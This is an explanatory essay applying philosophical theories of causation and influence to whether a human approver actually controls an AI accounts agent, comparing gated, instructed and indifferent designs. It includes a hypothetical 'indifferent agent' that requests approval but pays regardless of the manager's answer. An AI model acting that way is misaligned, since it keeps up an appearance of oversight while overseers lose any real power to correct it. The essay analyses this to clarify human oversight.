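# Causal influence as a test of human control over AI

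## Why is "it would not have acted without approval" a poor test of human control?

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that takes actions on someone's behalf, such as sending messages, editing files or moving money. A common safeguard is to require approval. The agent proposes a step and is supposed to act only after a person agrees to it. In its January 2026 framework for such agents, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) advises organisations to define checkpoints that require human approval, for instance before high-stakes or irreversible actions.

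Whether the person at the checkpoint controls the agent is partly a causal question, and there are two different ways to test it. The first is to ask whether the agent would have acted without the approval. The second is to ask how much its action would have varied if the person had said something different, an approach that grew out of the philosopher David Lewis's late account of causation as influence and James Woodward's work on fine-grained control. The without-approval test is older and simpler. Courts use a version of it, and it is well established in current writing on AI oversight. But it fails as a test of control in ordinary cases, and philosophers' repairs to it since the 1970s serve a purpose other than testing control.

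### One invoice, three agents

Suppose an accounts agent is handling a supplier's invoice. It can pay in full, pay half, wait or cancel. It asks the manager what to do, she answers "pay in full", and it does. Three agents with very different designs would all produce this exchange. A gated agent pays in full if she approves and otherwise waits. An instructed agent carries out whichever of the four instructions she gives, and pays in full if it hears nothing. An indifferent agent asks for her approval but pays in full whatever she answers, and even if she doesn't answer.

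| The manager's answer | Gated agent | Instructed agent | Indifferent agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Pay in full" (approval) | pays in full | pays in full | pays in full |
| "Pay half" | waits | pays half | pays in full |
| "Wait" | waits | waits | pays in full |
| "Cancel" | waits | cancels | pays in full |
| No answer | waits | pays in full | pays in full |

Only the case in the top row happened, and it is the same for all three agents. The agents differ only in the other rows, so philosophers turn here to counterfactuals, which are statements about what would have been true if things had been different.

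An event E counterfactually depends on an event C if E would not have happened without C. Collins, in *Counterfactuals, Causation, and Preemption*, calls this "whether-whether" dependence, because whether one event occurs depends on whether the other does. Lawyers call it the but-for test. Lewis built a theory of causation on it in 1973.

Without the manager's approval, the gated agent would have waited, so it passes the test. The instructed agent would have paid even if it had heard nothing from her, so it fails, as does the indifferent agent. The test therefore groups an agent that would have paid half or cancelled if the manager had told it to with one that ignores her, and ranks both below an agent that lets her choose only between paying and holding. This ranking is wrong if the test is meant to measure how much say she had.

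The instructed agent passes the test if "without the approval" covers the case where the manager says "cancel" instead. Lewis's own reading was stricter. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001, revised 2024), he held that to suppose a cause absent is to imagine it cut cleanly out of history with no fragment left behind, which in this case leaves silence. Other philosophers, including Jonathan Schaffer, build the comparison into the causal claim, so that this rather than that caused one thing rather than another. On this account, the manager's saying "pay in full" rather than "cancel" made the instructed agent pay rather than cancel, but her saying it rather than nothing made no difference. Both statements are true, and a test with a single yes-or-no answer can't capture both.

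The test can also mislead if we infer a different past from the missing approval. Suppose the indifferent agent puts forward only invoices that match a purchase order, and the manager approves exactly those. The company's records then show a payment after every approval and never a payment without one. One could argue that if she had not approved, the invoice must have lacked a purchase order, so the agent would not have paid. Lewis's standard reading excludes such "backtracking" reasoning. It keeps history as it was until just before the approval and changes only what follows from its absence. On that reading, the indifferent agent pays anyway, and the records are no evidence that the manager's approval mattered.

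Agents built on language models do not always respond the same way to the same input, but this randomness is a smaller problem for the test. Lewis later offered a version for cases involving chance, in which the payment depends on the approval if it would have been much less likely without the approval. A gated agent that still makes the payment after one in a hundred refusals would pass.

### A second approver

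Suppose the manager has a deputy, the gated agent needs approval from only one of them, and both approve the payment at the same moment. The agent would still have made the payment if only one of them had approved. By this test, then, neither person's approval mattered, even though both approved and the agent acted on their approval. Philosophers call this overdetermination: two causes are present, either would have been enough alone, and neither has a better claim to be the cause.

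The simple test gives the opposite result for a company that requires both signatures, because the payment depends on each approval and each person can block it. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, describes the same two structures using a forest fire, a dropped match and a bolt of lightning. In one version either the match or the lightning is enough to burn the forest, and in the other it takes both. The test is a decent guide to who could have stopped the payment when both signatures are required, but it fails when there are more signatures than the payment needs.

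Lewis thought overdetermination was a poor test case for theories of causation because people have no clear judgement about it. They do have clear judgements about preemption, in which two possible causes are present but only one produces the effect and the other is an unused backup. Suppose the deputy is under orders to approve the payment at five o'clock if the manager has not. The manager approves it at four, the agent pays, and the deputy does nothing. Her approval clearly caused the payment, but the payment did not depend on it, because without it the deputy would have approved at five and the supplier would still have had the money by evening.

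Lewis's first remedy was to define a cause as anything at the head of a chain of events in which each depends on the one before. Her approval puts a payment order with her name on it into the bank's queue, and that order would not exist without her approval. If the deputy sees the order at five, closes the file and goes home, no one is left to step in when the bank runs its queue at six, so the payment depends on the order. Her approval therefore counts as a cause of the payment, even though the payment would have been made without it.

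The remedy fails if the backup stays active until the end. Suppose both of them send approvals and hers arrives a second earlier. The agent pays on hers, and his arrives after the invoice is closed. The payment doesn't depend on any step between her approval and the payment, because his message is already on its way at every point. Collins and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy both treat this "late" preemption as the case that defeated Lewis's 1973 theory. In their standard version, two children, Suzy and Billy, throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first.

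The test can fail even when no second person is involved. The instructed agent pays by default when it hears nothing. This default is a backup for the manager's instruction, so the test fails for much the same reason as it does with the deputy.

### Holding everything else fixed

The repair that most philosophers and computer scientists now use starts from a structural model: a list of variables, with an equation for each that fixes its value from the values of others. For the two approvals that arrive a second apart, let *M* and *D* stand for the manager's and the deputy's approvals, *MT* for "her approval triggers the payment" and *DT* for "his approval triggers the payment". The equations are:

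- *MT* = *M*
- *DT* = *D* and not *MT*
- *Paid* = *MT* or *DT*

To find out what would have happened if a variable had been different, we use an intervention: we set the variable from outside so that its usual causes no longer affect it. In the model, this means replacing the variable's equation with a fixed value. In the office, a tester would enter "no" in the approval field regardless of what the manager thinks of the invoice. Because the tester's "no" does not depend on the invoice, the backtracking mistake cannot arise.

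If *M* is set to "no", the equations still give a payment, by way of the deputy. But the deputy's approval did not in fact trigger the payment, and if *DT* is held at that value while *M* is set to "no", no payment occurs. Her approval therefore counts as a cause. The deputy's approval fails the same test, because holding other variables at their actual values never makes the payment depend on it.

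Halpern turned this into a definition of an actual cause, that is, of an event that in fact brought about a particular outcome. *X = x* is an actual cause of an outcome φ if both occurred, and if there are an alternative value *x′* and a set of other variables *W*, held at the values *w* they actually had, such that

$$[X \leftarrow x',\ W \leftarrow w]\ \neg\varphi$$

or in words, φ fails once one sets *X* to *x′* while *W* stays put. (A further clause prunes idle extras, so that dropping a cigarette and sneezing does not count as the cause of a fire.) With *W* empty, this is the but-for test again. The definition is in working use: *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) builds on it, and lists refinements by other hands up to 2025.

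The repair also helps with the three agents. The definition requires only that *some* alternative value would have prevented the outcome, so we can let the manager's answer take all five values in the table. The gated agent would not have paid if she had stayed silent, and the instructed agent would not have paid if she had answered "cancel". The indifferent agent would have paid under all five values. Her answer therefore caused the payment in the first two cases but not in the third, which matches intuition.

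The repaired test still doesn't measure how much control the manager has. She can get two different outcomes from the gated agent and four from the instructed agent, yet both pass, as would an agent that understood forty instructions. The test also counts her as the actual cause of a payment she had no power to stop. Her approval arrived a second before the deputy's, so if she had refused, his message would have triggered the payment a moment later. The test identifies her as the cause by holding the deputy's backup approval fixed, which means it ignores the very thing that limited her control.

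When a manager and a deputy both approve a payment and either approval would have been enough, the payment is overdetermined, and definitions of causation disagree about whether each approval caused it. On the earlier definitions that Halpern developed with Judea Pearl, which allow other variables to take values they did not actually have, each approval is a cause. On his 2015 definition, only the pair is a cause, and each approval is "part of a cause". Andreas and Günther (2022), in *Actual Causation*, do not ask what would have happened without the cause. They delete enough information about what occurred from the model to leave the outcome open, then put the candidate cause back and see whether the outcome follows. On this test, each approval is again a full cause. These disagreements about the concept of causation are serious, but they do not affect what the manager could have achieved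 by answering otherwise. In all three treatments, the manager could have achieved little, because the deputy had also approved.

The verdict can even change with the choice of variables. Halpern shows that if the fire model has separate variables for "lightning only", "match only" and "both", the lightning and the match go from being parts of a cause to being causes. The same would happen to the manager and the deputy if a payment log had separate fields for "manager alone", "deputy alone" and "both". Halpern defends this by arguing that a modeller who includes such variables evidently cares how the outcome came about. That seems fair for explanation, but it would be a strange property in a measure of control, since adding fields to a log gives no one more power over a payment.

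Freezing can also credit people with too much influence. Halpern discusses an example of Ned Hall's in which an engineer pulls a lever that sends a train down the right-hand track instead of the left, and the tracks rejoin before the station. If the model has a variable for each track, one can hold "the train did not take the left track" fixed, put the lever back, and get a train that never arrives, so pulling the lever counts as a cause of the arrival. Halpern avoids this result by adding a rule about normality, since a train that stays off the left track with the lever set to the left is less normal than what really happened. Andreas and Günther consider the difficulty one of principle, because the same method that solves preemption and overdetermination gives the wrong answer here. The case of the instructed agent has the same structure if the manager can only say "pay in full" or stay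 silent, because her instruction and her silence lead to payment by different routes, but the supplier gets the money either way. Her case differs from the engineer's because she could also have said "cancel".

### The test in current use

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) gives a careful statement of the without-approval test. It tries to clarify the phrases "human in the loop" and "human on the loop", which engineers and lawyers use in conflicting ways. It defines a human in the loop, or "gate", as someone without whose contribution the process cannot effectively generate a decision. A human on the loop, or "switch", stands outside a process that produces decisions by default, and can intervene to prevent, modify or override them. The revised text places the dividing line between two neighbouring levels of a well-known automation scale by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens.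 The human is a gate if the computer acts only once the human approves, and a switch at the next level, where the computer gives the human a limited time to veto.

Their "switch" is a power to correct a decision, which may include modifying it as well as stopping it. Writers on fine-grained control use "switch" for an on/off control, in contrast to a dial, and the word has that meaning from here on. The two meanings conflict awkwardly, because in the on/off sense the gated agent is the one that gives the manager a switch.

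By Baum and Laux's definitions, the manager is in the loop with the gated agent, which pays nothing until she approves. She is on the loop with the instructed agent, which pays in full unless she reduces, postpones or cancels the payment. She is neither in nor on the loop with the indifferent agent, even though it asks her permission every time.

Some cases are harder to classify. Waiting is one of the four things the accounts agent can do. If waiting counts as a decision, the gated agent does decide by default, and the manager is on the loop, with the power to turn waiting into paying. Baum and Laux acknowledge that the classification depends on how one draws the boundaries of the process. A slightly different version of the indifferent agent does nothing until the manager replies, then pays regardless of what she says. Her reply is now necessary for the payment, which makes her a gate,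 but its content still cannot affect the payment. The manager and deputy who can each approve alone seem to fit neither definition. The process can run with only one of them, so neither is in the loop. Neither can stop a payment the other has approved, so neither has the corrective power of someone on the loop.

Baum and Laux do not claim that a gate amounts to control. A mandatory sign-off remains a gate, they write, "however routine", and a person who clicks "approve" without judgement is in the loop but oversees nothing. They define oversight as a role on the loop, which requires a person who is systematically prepared to monitor the process and in a position to intervene. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), a three-month study of people who oversee AI systems, adopts this taxonomy and repeats that a gate passed as a matter of routine supplies no oversight. The people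 who use the test most carefully therefore already know that passing it is not enough. But their definitions do not distinguish a person on the loop who can only cancel a payment from one who can also halve or delay it.

European data protection law has faced the same problem. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing", and Baum and Laux argue that, as worded, it would not cover a decision with a human in the chain. The official guidelines of 2018 closed this loophole. According to *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, a page from the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), someone who routinely applies automatically generated profiles to people "without any actual influence on the result" does not count as human involvement. If no profile takes effect until that person applies it, none of the decisions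 would have happened without them, but each still counts as automated under the guidelines.

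## How does Lewis's idea of influence decide whose order was followed?

Under the European guidelines, the question is whether a person had "actual influence on the result", and Lewis's later theory of causation relies on a similar idea. In *Causation as Influence* (2000), he again changed his mind about how to repair the counterfactual theory. He now considered how the effect would have varied if the cause had been different, not only whether it would have happened without the cause. One of his main reasons was an example about soldiers.

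### The major and the sergeant

A major and a sergeant shout "Advance!" at the same moment, and the soldiers hear both and advance. They know that they must obey the major if the two disagree. Bas van Fraassen invented the example, which illustrates trumping, a kind of causation in which one cause outranks another. Lewis credits Jonathan Schaffer with discovering trumping. Schaffer's *Trumping Preemption* (2000) presented it as a new variety of preemption and a problem for every existing counterfactual theory. Lewis concludes that the soldiers advance because the major orders it, and that the sergeant's order is an unused backup.

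Explaining why the sergeant's order is only a backup is surprisingly hard. If either the major or the sergeant had kept quiet, the soldiers would still have advanced on the other's order, so the advance depends on neither order. Lewis's older remedy, a chain in which each event depends on the one before, does not obviously help either. A soldier's hearing the major depends on the major's shout, but the soldier also heard the sergeant and would have advanced without hearing the major.

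Nothing clearly interrupts the sergeant's order on its way to the soldiers, either. When Suzy's rock breaks the bottle first, Billy's rock never hits intact glass, so the chain of events from his throw stops before it can break the bottle. Lewis calls this "cutting", and he used to think that all preemption worked this way. He allows that the major's voice might block the sergeant's signal somewhere in a soldier's brain. But it might not, so a general theory of preemption can't assume that it does.

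The longer version of Lewis's article, *Causation as Influence* (2004), adds a case with two spells. By a law of magic, what happens at midnight must match the first spell cast that day. In the morning Merlin casts a spell to turn a prince into a frog, in the evening Morgana casts the same spell, and at midnight the prince becomes a frog. Lewis stipulates that no intermediate events connect a spell to its result, so there is nothing to block. Merlin's spell still seems to be the one that worked.

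The soldiers example also gave Lewis a reason to drop a repair to his theory that he had favoured in the 1980s. He had proposed judging Suzy's throw by comparing it with an identical throw made when Billy is nowhere near. The shattering depends on that throw, so Suzy's actual throw counts as a cause too. But the sergeant's order is just like one given with no major present, which would plainly cause an advance. By the same reasoning, the sergeant's order would count as a cause of this advance, which is wrong.

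### From "whether" to "when" and "how"

Lewis built his new account in steps, starting with the rocks. Without Suzy's throw, there would still have been a shattering, a moment later. An obvious response is to call that a different shattering, but this treats the event as so fragile that a tiny delay replaces it with another one. People normally count a meeting that starts five minutes late as the same meeting. Lewis thought there was no settled answer to how much delay or change turns one event into another.

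The philosopher L. A. Paul had avoided this problem in 1998 by proposing that we ask whether, without the cause, the effect would have occurred later or not at all. We can answer that without deciding whether the later event would have been the same one. The test works for the two approvals that arrive a second apart. Without the manager's approval, the agent would have paid a second later, on the deputy's, but removing the deputy's approval would not have changed when it paid. The manager's approval therefore caused the payment, and the deputy's did not.

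Paul's wording counts things that hasten an effect as causes but leaves out things that delay it, so Lewis, with her agreement, changed "later" to "at a different time". He then asked why a difference in time should matter more than a difference in manner. If the Australian outlaw Ned Kelly had not been hanged, he would still have died eventually, but in a different way as well as at a different time. So a cause may affect whether, when or how its effect occurs.

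Lewis introduced the term "alteration" to avoid having to say which of these differences produce a new event. An alteration of an event is an exact version of it or of some close alternative, and any change of time or manner gives a different alteration. A payment at 16:00:00 and a payment at 16:00:01 are two alterations, and Lewis deliberately leaves open whether they are the same payment.

This precision creates a problem, because almost everything makes some difference to exactly when and how an event occurs. If a poison works more slowly on a full stomach, the victim's dinner affects the exact time of death. A distant planet pulls very slightly on Suzy's rock, and so does Billy's rock. Lewis replies that we may ignore negligible differences, just as we call a box empty when it has a little dust in it. He admits that this is not quite enough, because if Billy's rock is nearly identical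 to Suzy's and only just behind it, removing Suzy's throw also makes a negligible difference. But it may still make a much larger difference than removing Billy's, and this comparison is what matters. The real contrast between the throws is a large difference of degree, although people talk as if one were the cause and the other were nothing.

But none of this helps decide whose order the soldiers followed, because without the major's order they could still advance at the same moment and in the same manner on the sergeant's.

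### Changing the order instead of removing it

Lewis's last step was to treat the cause in the same way as the effect, by changing the major's order instead of deleting it. If the major had shouted "Take cover!" while the sergeant shouted "Advance!", the soldiers would have taken cover. If he had shouted "Retreat!", they would have retreated. But if the sergeant had shouted either of those while the major shouted "Advance!", they would still have advanced. A test that only removes orders cannot detect this difference between the two officers.

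Lewis's definition of influence generalises the point. Let *C* and *E* be two distinct events that both happened. Take a substantial range of alterations of *C*, written *C*₁, *C*₂ and so on, which includes the one that actually occurred and none that is too distant from it. For each of them, ask what would have followed, and write the answers as *E*₁, *E*₂ and so on. Then *C* influences *E* if the answers are not all the same. In symbols,

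$$C_i \mathrel{\Box\!\!\rightarrow} E_i \ \text{ for every } i, \qquad E_i \neq E_j \ \text{ for some } i \text{ and } j,$$

where the arrow with a box means "if the first had occurred, the second would have occurred". Causation is slightly wider than influence on this account, because Lewis also counts a chain of influences as causation even if its first event does not influence its last.

Two different answers are enough to satisfy the definition, but Lewis says that influence also comes in degrees, "in a rough and multidimensional way". The degree depends on how many alterations of the cause there are, how varied they are, and how far apart they are, especially how far the others are from what actually happened. It also depends on how much the resulting alterations of the effect differ from one another. A major who can make his soldiers advance, retreat or take cover has more influence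 over them than one who can only start and stop them.

Lewis doesn't say how to weigh these dimensions against each other. Suppose one manager can shift the time of a payment by a few minutes in dozens of ways but can't prevent it, and another can only prevent it. Both have influence under his definition, but the article gives no way to determine who has more.

He also restricted the account to deterministic laws, under which the same cause in the same circumstances always has the same effect. He did not think the world was necessarily deterministic. He thought causation in the actual world probably needed an analysis in terms of chance, but that this raised separate problems. In one example from the 2004 version, two terrorists put unreliable bombs on different flights, only one bomb goes off, and a newspaper runs the headline "Airline bomb disaster". The bomb that failed made the headline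 more likely but did not cause it. Lewis could not exclude such cases without already assuming the notion of a cause. He hoped that his solutions for the deterministic case would carry over to causation involving chance.

This restriction matters for agents built on language models, because an instruction may change the odds of each action without guaranteeing any of them. Still, the bomb example is a bigger problem for an account of causation than for a test of control. Suppose the manager and the deputy each send an approval over an unreliable connection and only hers arrives. His approval did not cause the payment, but sending it made the payment more likely. A measure of how much say he had should probably give him some credit for that.

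### The manager's instruction and the agent's plan

The instructed agent is in much the same position as the soldiers. It pays in full if it hears nothing, so we can think of paying in full as its own plan for the invoice. The manager's instruction is also to pay in full. Either would have been enough, and the instruction outranks the plan:

$$\text{action} = \begin{cases} \text{the instruction,} & \text{if there is one} \\ \text{the plan,} & \text{if there is not} \end{cases}$$

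To apply Lewis's method, we change the instruction and leave the plan alone, then do the reverse. Changing the plan is an intervention like the tester's "no" in the approval field. For example, a tester could reset the agent's default from "pay in full" to "pay half" while keeping the manager's message the same. The table compares the instructed agent with the indifferent agent, assuming that the indifferent agent does whatever it planned.

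| What changes | What stays the same | Instructed agent | Indifferent agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction becomes "pay half" | plan: pay in full | pays half | pays in full |
| Instruction becomes "wait" | plan: pay in full | waits | pays in full |
| Instruction becomes "cancel" | plan: pay in full | cancels | pays in full |
| Plan becomes "pay half" | instruction: pay in full | pays in full | pays half |
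| Plan becomes "wait" | instruction: pay in full | pays in full | waits |
| Plan becomes "cancel" | instruction: pay in full | pays in full | cancels |

With the instructed agent, the manager is in the major's position. With the indifferent agent, the plan is in that position, and the manager's instruction is like the sergeant's order. The without-approval test put these two agents in the same class, but Lewis's test puts them at opposite extremes. Experiments can measure how well current AI systems keep to such a ranking when instructions conflict.

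The result depends on whether the tester holds one factor fixed while changing the other. Suppose the agent shows the manager its plan and she always repeats it back as her instruction. If the tester changes the plan and lets her respond, her instruction and the payment both change, so the plan influences the payment through her. But if the tester changes only her instruction, the agent still follows it. Both findings are correct, because the agent follows her instruction when it differs from the plan, even though the plan determines her instruction whenever she is left to respond.

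### Silence or refusal

Varying the instruction also removes an ambiguity in the without-approval test, because "What if there had been no approval?" could mean at least three things.

Taken literally, "if the manager had not approved the payment" refers to the nearest possibility in which that exact approval does not occur. Lewis points out that something almost identical could occur instead. If the manager types "Pay it in full" a second later, and we count that as a different event, her original approval has not occurred but the agent still pays. On this reading, hardly anything would count as a cause. Lewis's earlier rule excludes this reading by requiring that we imagine the event completely removed, so that the manager says nothing. In ordinary conversation, however, the alternative to approving something is often refusing it.

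The gated agent waits under both silence and refusal, so it makes no difference which we choose. That may be part of why the without-approval question seems so natural for approval systems. For the instructed agent and the major, the answer depends on the choice. If the major is silent, the soldiers advance on the sergeant's order, and if he shouts "Retreat!" they retreat.

If we consider a range of alternatives, we don't have to decide which one is the real absence of approval. Lewis allows the range to include removing the cause completely but doesn't require it. For the manager, the range can include the slightly reworded approval, silence, and instructions to pay half, wait or cancel. The instructed agent would respond to these five alternatives with four different actions, including payment in full, and this variation is her influence over it. Lewis remarks that two absences can't differ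 slightly in detail, as two events can, so only one of the many possible alternatives to her message is silence.

The silent case still matters because it shows what the agent will do if the manager is ill or has missed the message, and a company might reasonably object to an agent that pays by default. But it does not show that the agent would have ignored her if she had objected.

Some ambiguity remains, because someone must still decide which alternatives are close enough to include. If the range contained only silence and slightly reworded approvals, the instructed agent would appear not to respond to her at all. Lewis describes the alternatives as "not-too-distant", and in discussing another example he accepts that this judgement can vary with our mood. But a disagreement about the range is at least explicit. Two people who disagree about whether "cancel" belongs in it can both see what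 the agent would do in response, whereas two people who answer the question about "no approval" differently may not realise that they are imagining different things.

### Is trumping a separate kind of causation?

Bernstein's *A Closer Look at Trumping* disputes that the soldiers are an example of anything new. It argues that such cases, once described in enough detail, turn out to be either ordinary early preemption, in which one process stops another before it reaches the effect, or an unusual form of overdetermination.

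Bernstein's main example is a safe with a time lock. At midnight, the safe responds to the first lock command of the day. One remote control sends a command at six in the morning, another sends one at noon, and the safe locks at midnight. Bernstein asks when the mechanism selects the command it will follow. If it does so at six, the noon command is disabled from the start and the case is early preemption. If it waits until midnight and then compares the times of the two commands, both processes have run to the effect. Either command was enough to lock the safe, and if the rule about times had failed, the case would have been plain overdetermination. She concludes that the noon command is a "funny sort of cause" and calls the case asymmetric overdetermination, in which one command actually contributes and the other would have done so if the first had been missing.

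Bernstein treats the officers in the same way. If they stand in front of the soldiers, the soldiers can see the major and know in advance that only his order will matter, so his order keeps the sergeant's from having any effect. If the officers are out of sight and the soldiers decide whom to obey after hearing both, the case is one of asymmetric overdetermination. Bernstein notes that Christopher Hitchcock, and L. A. Paul and Ned Hall, have also argued that trumping is simply overdetermination.

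If Bernstein is right about the officers who are in view, Lewis needed his new theory less than he thought. Once the major's order has blocked the sergeant's, the only process left that can make the soldiers advance is the one the major's order starts in their heads, so the older theory of causal chains gives the right answer. Bernstein also objects to the version in which the decision comes late. She finds it absurd that a law of nature would give one of two processes priority only after both are complete.

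That objection has much less force against computers. Her own examples include a university registration system that receives two requests for the last place on a course and compares their times at midnight. An accounts agent could easily work the same way, storing both its plan and the manager's instruction and applying the rule of rank only when it acts. It could instead discard its plan as soon as the instruction arrives, and an outside observer may be unable to tell which it does. On Bernstein's classification, the plan's status depends on this detail of the software.

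The pattern of influence is the same in both versions of the officers' story. The soldiers would act differently if the major's order were different, but not if the sergeant's were. Bernstein agrees that the two orders differ causally, and she says she is not concerned with whether trumping refutes counterfactual theories. Her argument is about how to classify the losing cause. That classification matters less to the manager than the fact that the agent would have paid half if she had told it to.

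### What can richer variables do without influence?

The structural models of the previous section pose a more serious challenge. Perhaps Lewis discovered only that two values, "gave the order" and "didn't give the order", are too few for a variable. Halpern and Hitchcock (2011) make this point about the soldiers in *Actual causation and the art of modeling*. If the only possible order is to march, the officers' orders can never conflict, so a model can't express the rule that the soldiers obey the major in a conflict. A model with three values (no order, an order to march and some other order) can express that rule.

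They use a stuck front door to show how many values a variable needs. A normal push won't open the door but a hard one will, so "hard push or not" is enough to explain whether it opens. If any push also sets off a burglar alarm, we need a third value to explain the alarm, since we must distinguish a normal push from no push. In the same way, "approved or not" may be enough to predict whether the gated agent pays, but it leaves out most of what the instructed agent can do.

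Allowing more possible orders does not settle the matter for every definition of actual cause. In *Causes and Explanations*, Halpern and Pearl (2005) let each officer order an advance, order a retreat or do nothing. The soldiers follow the major if he gives an order and the sergeant if he does not. On the definition they used then, both orders to advance still cause the advance, because the definition lets us suppose that the major was silent, and in that case the advance depends on the sergeant's order. Only one of the two orders is what they call a "strong cause". By their equation it must be the major's, which produces an advance whatever the sergeant does. They were content with this result, and said that their intuition did not completely agree with Schaffer's and Lewis's.

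Halpern and Pearl could make the major's order the only cause by adding a variable for the sergeant's "effective" order, which is blank whenever the major speaks. This represents soldiers who first check whether the major has given an order and, if he has, ignore the sergeant. But they also describe soldiers who first check whether the orders conflict and, if they don't, listen only to the sergeant, perhaps because his accent is clearer. For those soldiers, they say, the sergeant's order is the cause. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021), which holds that the sergeant did not cause the charge, observes that Halpern and Pearl saw no problem in their original verdict but still showed how extra variables would change it.

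The soldiers who prefer the sergeant's accent respond to every combination of orders exactly as the other soldiers do. They change what they do when the major changes his order, but not when the sergeant changes his. As far as the content of the orders goes, the major has all the influence, even though these soldiers were listening to the sergeant. (If they also matched their pace to the sergeant's voice, he would have some influence over how they advanced.) This may count against influence as an account of whose order the soldiers followed, but it is the right result if we want to know who could have sent them somewhere else.

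Halpern's 2015 definition doesn't need the extra variable, because it doesn't let us assume the major is silent when we test the sergeant's order. Changing the major's order stops the advance, but no change to the sergeant's order does while the major's "Advance!" is held fixed. *What caused what?* (2017) reports the same division between the definitions in a version where the officers tell a corporal to shoot. The two earlier Halpern-Pearl definitions count the sergeant's order as a cause, while Halpern's 2015 definition and one by Brad Weslake do not.

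*What caused what?* also gives the major's order a score, 1.17, as the sole cause. We can reproduce the figure by treating all nine combinations of what the officers might do as equally likely. The corporal shoots in four of them, and in three of those four the major has ordered it. Learning that the corporal shot therefore raises the probability that the major ordered it from 1/3 to 3/4, and

$$\log_2 \frac{3/4}{1/3} = \log_2 2.25 \approx 1.17.$$

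Influence comes in degrees. The degree measures how strongly the shot depends on the order, not how many different things the major could have made the corporal do.

Schaffer brings in the alternatives differently, through "rather than" claims. For example, the major's shouting "Advance!" rather than "Retreat!" caused the soldiers to advance rather than retreat. No matching claim about the sergeant is true while the major's order stays the same. Each such claim compares two entries in one of Lewis's ranges, so a pattern of influence contains many of them. Although Schaffer discovered trumping, he did not have to accept Lewis's response to it, and he published a criticism of the influence account in 2001.

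So a model with rich enough variables and a suitable definition can pick out the major without mentioning influence, but it doesn't compare how much influence two causes have. Suppose an accounts agent obeys its manager when she says "cancel", but treats anything else she says as advice and follows its own plan. The plan is to pay in full, she says "pay in full", and the agent pays. Halpern's definition counts her instruction and the plan equally as actual causes, because the agent would not have paid if she had said "cancel" or if the plan had been to wait. But if we vary her instruction and keep the plan the same, we get only two actions, payment in full and cancellation, whereas if we vary the plan and keep her instruction the same, we get all four actions.

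The model already contains this information because, as Halpern and Hitchcock say, its equations describe the results of every intervention it can represent, whatever actually happened. A definition of actual cause needs only one alternative value that would have prevented the outcome. Lewis looks at what the effect would have been across the whole range of alternative values. On the dimensions he lists, the agent's plan has more influence over this payment than the manager does.

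## Can a person cause an AI's action without controlling it, or control it without causing it?

Lewis offered influence as an account of causation. Suppose someone could cause an event with almost no influence over it, or have a great deal of influence over it without causing it. Such a case would count against his theory, though influence might still be the right way to tell who was in control. Schaffer, whose work on trumping had helped lead Lewis to the new theory, produced one within a year.

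### The button and the switchboard

Schaffer (2001), in *Causation, influence, and effluence*, puts Pam in a locked room with a single button and Bob in a locked room with a vast switchboard. A third person, Vic, sits strapped to a chair and covered with electrodes. Pam presses her button, Bob just watches, and the current electrocutes Vic. Schaffer makes four claims about the story:

1. Pam's pressing the button causes the electrocution.
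2. Bob's watching does not cause it.
3. Pam's pressing has no significant influence on the electrocution, because a button is all she has.
4. Bob's watching has as much influence on it as one likes, because he has switches, knobs and dials to hand.

Influence is not necessary for causation if Pam caused the electrocution without influencing it, and influence is not sufficient for causation if Bob influenced the electrocution without causing it.

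Schaffer thinks it obvious that Pam "did it" and Bob didn't. A detective could explain Vic's fate by pointing to what Pam did, and a judge would blame her, but Bob's watching explains nothing. Schaffer also warns Lewis against accepting Bob as a cause. Many philosophers hold that a person sees something only if it causes a matching experience. A patient in a laboratory might hallucinate, at random, a man walking in just as Bob really walks in. Bob could turn a dial and change what the patient experiences, so his presence has plenty of influence over it. If that were enough for causation, the patient would count as seeing Bob, which is plainly wrong.

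Schaffer grants that Pam has significant influence if Vic would get no shock when she leaves the button alone, and then changes the story to remove that influence. How Pam presses the button already makes no difference, since the shock is the same whether she uses her thumb or her nose. Now suppose that a backup, Bob, will electrocute Vic if Pam is even a millisecond late. Vic will then be shocked whatever Pam does, and she can delay it by a millisecond at most. Suppose also that an electrician finished wiring her button only at the instant she pressed it. If she had pressed it any earlier, nothing would have happened, and Bob would have delivered the same shock at the same time as she actually did. Pam still causes the shock, even though her only remaining influence is over one millisecond of its timing, about as much as a barking dog has over a shooting if the noise makes the sniper fire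 a moment early.

Under Merlin's law of magic, the first spell cast each day takes effect at midnight. At noon, Pam presses a magic button to electrocute Vic. At six, Bob sets his magic switchboard to electrocute Vic too. Pam's spell takes effect at midnight because it was first. Her button can cast only one spell, and without it Bob's spell would have been first and done the same thing at midnight, without even a millisecond's difference. Schaffer concludes that Lewis's solution to the Merlin case worked only because Merlin could have cast other spells.

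Schaffer thinks Lewis leaves out a physical process running from cause to effect, which Schaffer calls "effluence". The current traces back to Pam's hand, not Bob's. An AI agent's log mostly records effluence. It can show whose message set off a payment, but not whether a different message would have led to a different outcome.

### The approver and the standby supervisor

In the original story, Pam had significant control over what happened to Vic, because she determined whether and when he got a shock. Once Bob is waiting to act a millisecond later, she still gives Vic the shock, but what happens to him is no longer up to her. Similarly, the manager caused the agent's action without controlling it, because her deputy's approval reached the agent a second after hers.

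Bob's counterpart is a standby supervisor, who could step in and change what an AI does but is not needed for it to act. If he is also prepared to monitor the agent, he is on the loop in Baum and Laux's sense. Suppose the accounts agent pays in full by default, and the supervisor has a console from which he can halve, postpone or cancel a payment. He watches it pay and does nothing. He could still have changed that payment far more than the manager could with her one-second lead. Schaffer's intuition that Bob "didn't do it" doesn't count against this, because it is about who produced the result.

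Whether the supervisor controls the payment without causing it depends on whether omissions can be causes. Schaffer accepts that if Bob has a switch that would stop Pam, his failure to flip it is a cause of the electrocution. But Schaffer treats this failure as a different event from Bob's watching, which is not a cause. By the same reasoning, the supervisor's failure to press "cancel" is a cause of the payment because he had the power to stop it. So the safe conclusion is that he can control the payment without doing anything that causes it.

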